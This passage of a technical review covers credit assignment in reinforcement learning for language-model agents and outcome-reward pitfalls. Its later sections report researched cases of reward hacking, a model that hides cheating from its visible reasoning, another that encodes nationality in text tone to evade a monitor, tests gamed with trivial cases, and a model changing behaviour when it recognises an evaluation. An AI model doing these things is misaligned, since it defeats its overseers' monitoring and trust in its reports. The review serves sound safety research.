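4. Add this step advantage to the rollout's advantage.

In an example from WebShop, one agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another agent clicks "next page" instead and fails. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95, the right click comes one step before the end and the wrong click comes three steps before it. After discounting, the right click scores 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and the "next page" click 0. Subtracting the mean of these scores, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives step advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

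The two clicks are ranked correctly, but the wrong one still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. In the successful rollout, their credit differs only because of the discount, so this part of the signal measures speed. The agent's input also includes its history, so two visits to the same page aren't quite the same situation. An agent that has already rejected one item has more information than one that has just arrived.

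Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight rollouts and averaged the results over three random seeds. The success rate on ALFWorld rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 90.8% with GiGPO. On WebShop it rose from 66.1% to 72.8%, or to 75.2% when GiGPO did not divide by the standard deviation. GiGPO's extra calculations added about half a second to an update of 363 seconds.

GiGPO depends on states recurring, and it reduces to GRPO if none do. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups of identical states contained at least two visits. In software repair, it is likely that states will often not recur, because every edit creates a new version of the program.

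### Judging actions in hindsight

An action that helps is more common in successful rollouts than in all rollouts from the same point. Bayes' theorem makes this exact for a score of 0 or 1:

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h, a)}{V(h)}$$

If an agent takes an action 30% of the time at some point in a task, but 60% of the successful runs from that point include it, the action doubles the chance of success relative to the agent's average from that point. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that the practical difficulty is estimating the 60% figure, the probability of the action given the outcome.

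*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets this estimate from the agent's own language model. The method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the prompt and measures the probability the model now gives to each recorded action, averaged over the action's tokens. This takes one pass through the network and 8.3% of the total training time.

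In theory, each action's hindsight probability should be divided by that action's ordinary probability, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight probability over all actions in the rollout. Suppose a rollout has two actions: a routine one with a probability of 0.99 with or without hindsight, and a decisive one that hindsight raises from 0.30 to 0.60. The true ratios are 1 for the routine action and 2 for the decisive one. HCAPO divides both hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.795, and gets 1.25 for the routine action and 0.75 for the decisive one.

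The method then multiplies the ratio by the score of the rollout that took the action, whereas the theory averages over all rollouts from that point, whichever action they took. Applying the ratio only to the chosen action counts that action's quality twice. If $V$ is 0.5 and $Q$ is 0.75, the exact ratio is 1.5 and the average result is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, but a success rate cannot exceed 1. HCAPO normalises these values, sets negative ones to zero in successful rollouts and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. The method is better understood as a heuristic weighting than as an estimate of $Q$.

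HCAPO still reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop with the same 7B model, and its WebShop rollouts averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier work instead of rerunning those methods, and their table omits the version of GiGPO that scored 75.2% on WebShop. They also report that HCAPO averaged 48.3% on seven sets of search questions, against 47.2% for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven individual results average 47.3%. The evidence therefore favours HCAPO over GRPO but not clearly over GiGPO.

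### Rerunning one suspected turning point

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, September 2026) describes PROVER, which uses a language model to choose which part of a rollout to test and real reruns to decide how much credit to give it. PROVER applies to groups of rollouts in which some, but fewer than half, succeed. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini by default, compares one success with the failures and picks a segment of at most four turns that may have made the difference. The system restores the environment to its state before and after the segment, and the current policy continues eight times from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment, PROVER adds the difference to the advantage of the model's tokens in that segment. It ignores negative differences and doesn't train on the continuations.

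| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as PROVER | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% | 59.9% |
| SPO, values at successive boundaries | 94.3% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 60.6% |
| CriticSearch, a model labels each action | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 62.3% |
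| PROVER with random segments | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| PROVER | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% |

With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 54.1% under GRPO to 59.4%. In the row with extra rollouts, the control that many studies of finer credit lack, more sampling alone did not help GRPO. Random segments did not help either, so the judge's choice of segments matters. A stronger judge, the full GPT-5.4, wasn't better, with an average of 62.4%.

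Eight continuations per point give a noisy estimate. If a segment has no effect and the chance of success is 50%, the measured difference is positive 40% of the time. Since PROVER keeps only positive differences, such a segment gets an average bonus of about 0.1. But luck can't explain all the credit, because on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching, 62.5% of the judge's segments had a positive difference, compared with 19.5% of random ones.

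PROVER generated 2.4% more tokens on ALFWorld and 16.8% more on SearchQA. The time per update rose more, by about 10% and 62%, so the control with equal rollouts doesn't match PROVER's total compute. The reported uncertainty comes from three evaluation runs, not from repeated training. The method also needs an environment that a trainer can restore.

### A teacher that knows the outcome

*ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) combines GRPO with on-policy distillation. A single score can't show which turns a teacher should correct most strongly, so the teacher reads the finished rollout and its outcome, then writes a one-line rule describing what worked or how to avoid the mistake. The trainer compares the teacher's probability for each action token with and without the rule. It keeps only increases if the rollout succeeded and only decreases if it failed. The average over an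 action's tokens sets how strongly the student must match the teacher on that action. The distillation loss doesn't apply to the student's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much this credit depends on the outcome by keeping a rollout unchanged and telling the teacher the opposite result. The credit changed substantially in 55.2% of turns on ALFWorld, 25.0% on WebShop and 50.0% on SearchQA. They take this as evidence that credit should depend on the outcome. It also shows that the method doesn't measure an action's advantage, which depends on the chances of success at that point and not on how one attempt ended. A teacher given the result may be assigning credit after the fact to fit it.

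The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and the student had 0.6 billion parameters. Averaged over ALFWorld's task types, the student scored 17.5% with GRPO alone, 29.8% with distillation alone and 56.9% with ToolOPD, above the teacher's 43.4%. On WebShop, the student's success rate was 10.9% with GRPO and 58.6% with ToolOPD, but on SearchQA it rose only from 31.6% to 32.4%.

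Adding a teacher accounted for most of the gain on ALFWorld, and the finer credit accounted for much less. Overall success was 14.8% with GRPO, 53.9% with GRPO and ordinary distillation, 54.7% when the teacher also saw the rule, and 59.4% with the full method. These percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, in which case the full method would have solved seven more tasks than GRPO with ordinary distillation.

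## What unwanted behaviour can a final score reinforce?

A verifier that compares only final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a proof, and training then makes every token of both more likely. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplies 3 by 2 to get six masks a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. Because the answer is right, the update reinforces the nonsensical statements as well as the correct arithmetic.

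### Bad credit and bad scores

The phrase "2 days in a day" probably had no effect on the answer. If so, reinforcing it adds noise that cancels out over many rollouts. Exact credit assignment would avoid this noise.

Even exact credit assignment reinforces a bad step if that step raises the score. Suppose that partway through a hard problem, a model can either derive the next result, which leads to the right answer 40% of the time, or jump to an answer it has partly memorized from its training text, which is right 70% of the time. It currently jumps in one rollout out of ten. The table compares the advantages under an answer-only verifier with those under a stricter score that also requires a sound derivation, assuming that every derivation that reaches the right answer is sound.

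| Choice | Probability | Right answer | Advantage, answer only | Right and sound | Advantage, soundness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.03 | 0.4 | +0.04 |
| Jump | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.36 |

Under the answer-only verifier, the jump to the answer raises the expected score. Uniform credit and exact credit both make the jump more likely, and exact credit does so with less noise. With a better method of credit assignment, the model would therefore learn to skip the derivation sooner. Training discourages the jump only if the score itself changes.

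### How often is the reasoning behind a correct answer wrong?

Uesato and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model solve school mathematics problems, then had people check the steps of solutions that reached the correct answer. For final-answer training, they sampled solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained the model to imitate them.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
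|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The models in the first two rows had different starting points as well as different training, though they are usually cited as evidence that training on final answers leads to bad reasoning. The model in the third row continues from the one in the first, and the rate of faulty reasoning hardly changes. Training on final answers seems to have left existing faults in place more than it created new ones. The human judgements were also uncertain. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only the faults that two raters agreed on, and 31.7%, which counts any fault that either rater saw.

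In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards based on its final answers. They then classified the flaws in its solutions to competition problems it had answered correctly.

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't 0, and $x$ happens to be 2 | 34 |
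| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule on three numbers and declares it true of all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the required one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

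These faults differ in seriousness. A teacher might take off a mark for the unchecked division, but cancelling the sixes is not a method at all. Any percentage for "flawed reasoning" depends heavily on how strict the judge is. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), using Claude as the judge, found flaws in 26% of the correct answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that general-purpose models had a much higher rate on AIME problems than models specialised in mathematics, mainly because they skipped steps and made logical errors.

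Mang and colleagues also tested the leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates are higher than they would be on a random set of problems, because the researchers had picked problems on which every correct answer from their own small model had unsound reasoning.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model evidently has some access to the answer before it reasons. Mang and colleagues think memorised problems are a likely contributor, though the link is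 only a correlation.

If a model can reach an answer without its written reasoning, the reasoning may contribute little to that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the reasoning affected the answer and how well it allowed someone to check it. The paper then trained separate models to answer the same tasks directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, final accuracy with and without reasoning differed by only about 5 points on average. Where at least one measure was high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Accuracy can therefore improve on some tasks even when the written reasoning contributes little to the answer.

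### Does training on answers favour sound reasoning?

A final score reinforces flawed reasoning whenever it reaches the right answer, but training should still discourage flawed reasoning overall if it fails more often than sound reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 20% of flawed attempts do. The pass rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. On average, sound attempts have an advantage of 0.9 − 0.48 = +0.42 and flawed ones 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28, even though a quarter of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning.

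*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends this conclusion with a theoretical analysis of the training prompts. Because base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, it also proposes a stricter pass@$k$ that counts an attempt only if a second model accepts both the reasoning and the answer. The theory doesn't guarantee that the benefit carries over to other problems.

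The argument weakens when sound attempts are rare. If only 1% of attempts in the example were sound, 96% of the correct answers would be flawed, and most groups of eight would contain no sound attempt. Nearly all updates would then reinforce one flawed approach over another. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning was worse on problems where the model's initial success rate was lower. On problems the model failed to learn, the reasoning did not improve during training, even when the model trained only on easier problems.

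*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studied models that read images as well as text. Training on final answers raised their average accuracy over five benchmarks, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by their reasoning stayed at 47.4%. The whole net gain consisted of correct answers that didn't follow from the reasoning. When a judge also ranked the correct answers to each prompt by the quality of their reasoning, the share of correct, supported answers rose to 54.7%.

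### Penalties on the visible answer

A developer may want to penalise something in the answer that users see but leave the hidden reasoning alone, so that people can still read there what the model is doing. One score for the whole completion doesn't allow that separation. Call the reasoning $z$, the visible answer $a$ and the penalty $P(a)$, with a weight of $\lambda$. The penalty contributes the following to the policy gradient:

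$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[P(a)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\right)\right]$$

The first term changes the reasoning, although $P$ doesn't depend on it directly. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and half of its reasoning texts openly mention the cheat. After open reasoning, 80% of its answers also mention the cheat, compared with 20% after silent reasoning. If each mention in an answer incurs a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.5, so open reasoning has an average advantage of −0.3 and silent reasoning has +0.3. Training therefore makes open reasoning rarer. Exact credit assignment would also discourage open reasoning, because it leads to more penalties. If the cheat still earns its reward, the model can keep cheating and just stop writing about it.

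A trainer can keep a penalty on the answer from directly penalizing the reasoning by applying it to the answer's tokens alone. The penalty still changes the network's parameters, which also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may start to avoid it in its reasoning. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would remove this indirect influence, provided that the trainer also kept the penalty out of the reasoning network's updates.

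A Google DeepMind experiment shows how a later reward can change earlier text. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the invented data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it every time.

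Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trained the rewrite. The model soon made better decisions than anyone could make without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of the text. Given the same income and expenses, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's, then rejected the English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the decisions became much worse, which confirms that they depended on nationality.

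The penalty may have had little effect. In one experiment the researchers reversed its sign by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used the coded version. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The monitor read all of the model's output, so the experiment is evidence about how credit reaches earlier text in general, not about hidden reasoning specifically.

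### Exploits of the scoring rule

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A simple example is a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. It scores 1, the same as a program that solves the problem, so training reinforces both equally.

Current models still do this, though measuring how often is getting harder. In quick tests that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as very tentative, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of rollouts on tasks built to tempt it. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But on one of the tasks, adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable's rate from 34% to 7%. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. Its average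 may therefore be low partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking during training is becoming harder.

A flawed score may also do damage beyond the tasks it grades, because an update that favours an exploit changes parameters the model uses for everything else. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute studied the effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They found some misaligned behaviour, but the rates were low and the error bars fairly wide. According to a discussion of the study, little can therefore be concluded about inoculation prompting, a remedy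 in which the training prompt openly permits the exploit.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, about how its actions could shape future models through training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) recounts an episode from Anthropic's training in which Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong, suspected that the answer key would reward that answer anyway, and weighed how training would punish an honest reply. A score for the final answer cannot detect any of that reasoning.

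### Judging the steps instead

If the score ignores how a model reached its answer, one response is to score the working. Uesato and colleagues give reasons for doing this beyond accuracy. People who judge steps approve the ones they can follow, so training favours working that people can understand. Judging each action separately also removes a motive for tampering. For example, an assistant trained on a user's total satisfaction over many conversations could gain by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If the reward for each action depends only on a judgement of that action, higher ratings in later conversations don't add to it.

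They recommend scoring outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and scoring steps elsewhere. They also expect mathematics to understate the problem, because a false step usually makes a correct answer less likely, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the user's rating.

A program can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision requires someone who knows how to design chips. Mang and colleagues get the expertise for grading from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes a marking scheme for each problem. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then uses the scheme to grade whole solutions from 0 to 10. The policy still gets one number per completion, so this method changes the score but still spreads credit uniformly across the completion.

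Training on these grades instead of on final answers reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini classified the solutions as sound or unsound, and had also produced the marking schemes and grades used to train the reward model. Human checkers found that it didn't favour the new model's solutions. But a problem counts as solved if Gemini wrongly accepts even one of the 1,024 attempts, so both percentages may be too high.

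Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

### Step judges make mistakes too

A policy can exploit a step judge, as it did when the summed scores of process reward models rewarded padding. Mang and colleagues compared how well three judges spotted unsound solutions, using F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Their own reward model scored 0.69, a prompted language model 0.55 and an existing process reward model 0.38. Of the solutions that their model gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. The judge also stays fixed while the policy changes, so it may misjudge valid approaches missing from its own training data.

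*Beyond Correctness* uses a step judge more cautiously, to filter answers that a verifier has already accepted. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. By those figures, the flawed share of the remaining correct answers falls from 26% to about 18%, a real but modest improvement for discarding half of them.

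Rewarding only the steps can also cause faults. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on step scores wrote long chains of individually plausible steps that contradicted one another. Weighting the reward 90% on the steps and 10% on the outcome worked better. These results come from a very small model, and GPT-4o labelled the errors.

### MONA: stopping credit between steps

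Most methods of credit assignment try to pass the final reward back to the earlier actions that earned it. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, deliberately prevents this. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action at that step will help later on, then the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad r_i + r^A_i$$

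The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful when judging the action. It gets no reward for the first step of a two-step scheme unless that step looks good to the overseer by itself.

In one of the experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for thorough tests. MONA doesn't favour them, because it trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9 that either kind of test earns.

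That is roughly what happened over ten training runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but it did worse on a separate set of good tests. In the loan task, MONA's decisions were about as good as they can be without knowing the applicant's nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect them.

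Both methods received the same rewards at every step, so denser feedback can't explain the difference. The ordinary agent learned the exploit because the reward for the second step also reinforced the first. One artificial feature of the programming experiment was its prompt, which told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there was room for improvement.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues computed it by having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the result, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. VinePPO and PROVER measure the value of a step in a similar way. Sampled continuations are good for finding which step led to the score, so they also bring the exploit back by rewarding the steps that set it up.

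MONA doesn't stop exploits that fit within one step. The programming agent could still write code that checks for each expected input and returns the stored output. An agent could also gain reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The method also changes nothing for a model that writes one answer and gets one score, because the whole completion is a single step. To apply MONA there, a trainer would have to divide the answer into parts and find someone able to judge each one.

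The drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one move that helped it win looked like a blunder to experts at first, and an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simulated puzzle. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing in two. They varied how many future steps counted towards each action's reward. When the overseer's approval was accurate, the agent behaved well with only the current step counted. When approval was noisier, the agent couldn't solve the task unless more steps counted, but counting too many led it to block the camera.

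For present systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring and detection of reward hacking rather than MONA. They intend MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warn against including a monitor's verdict in an ordinary training reward, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the unwanted behaviour.
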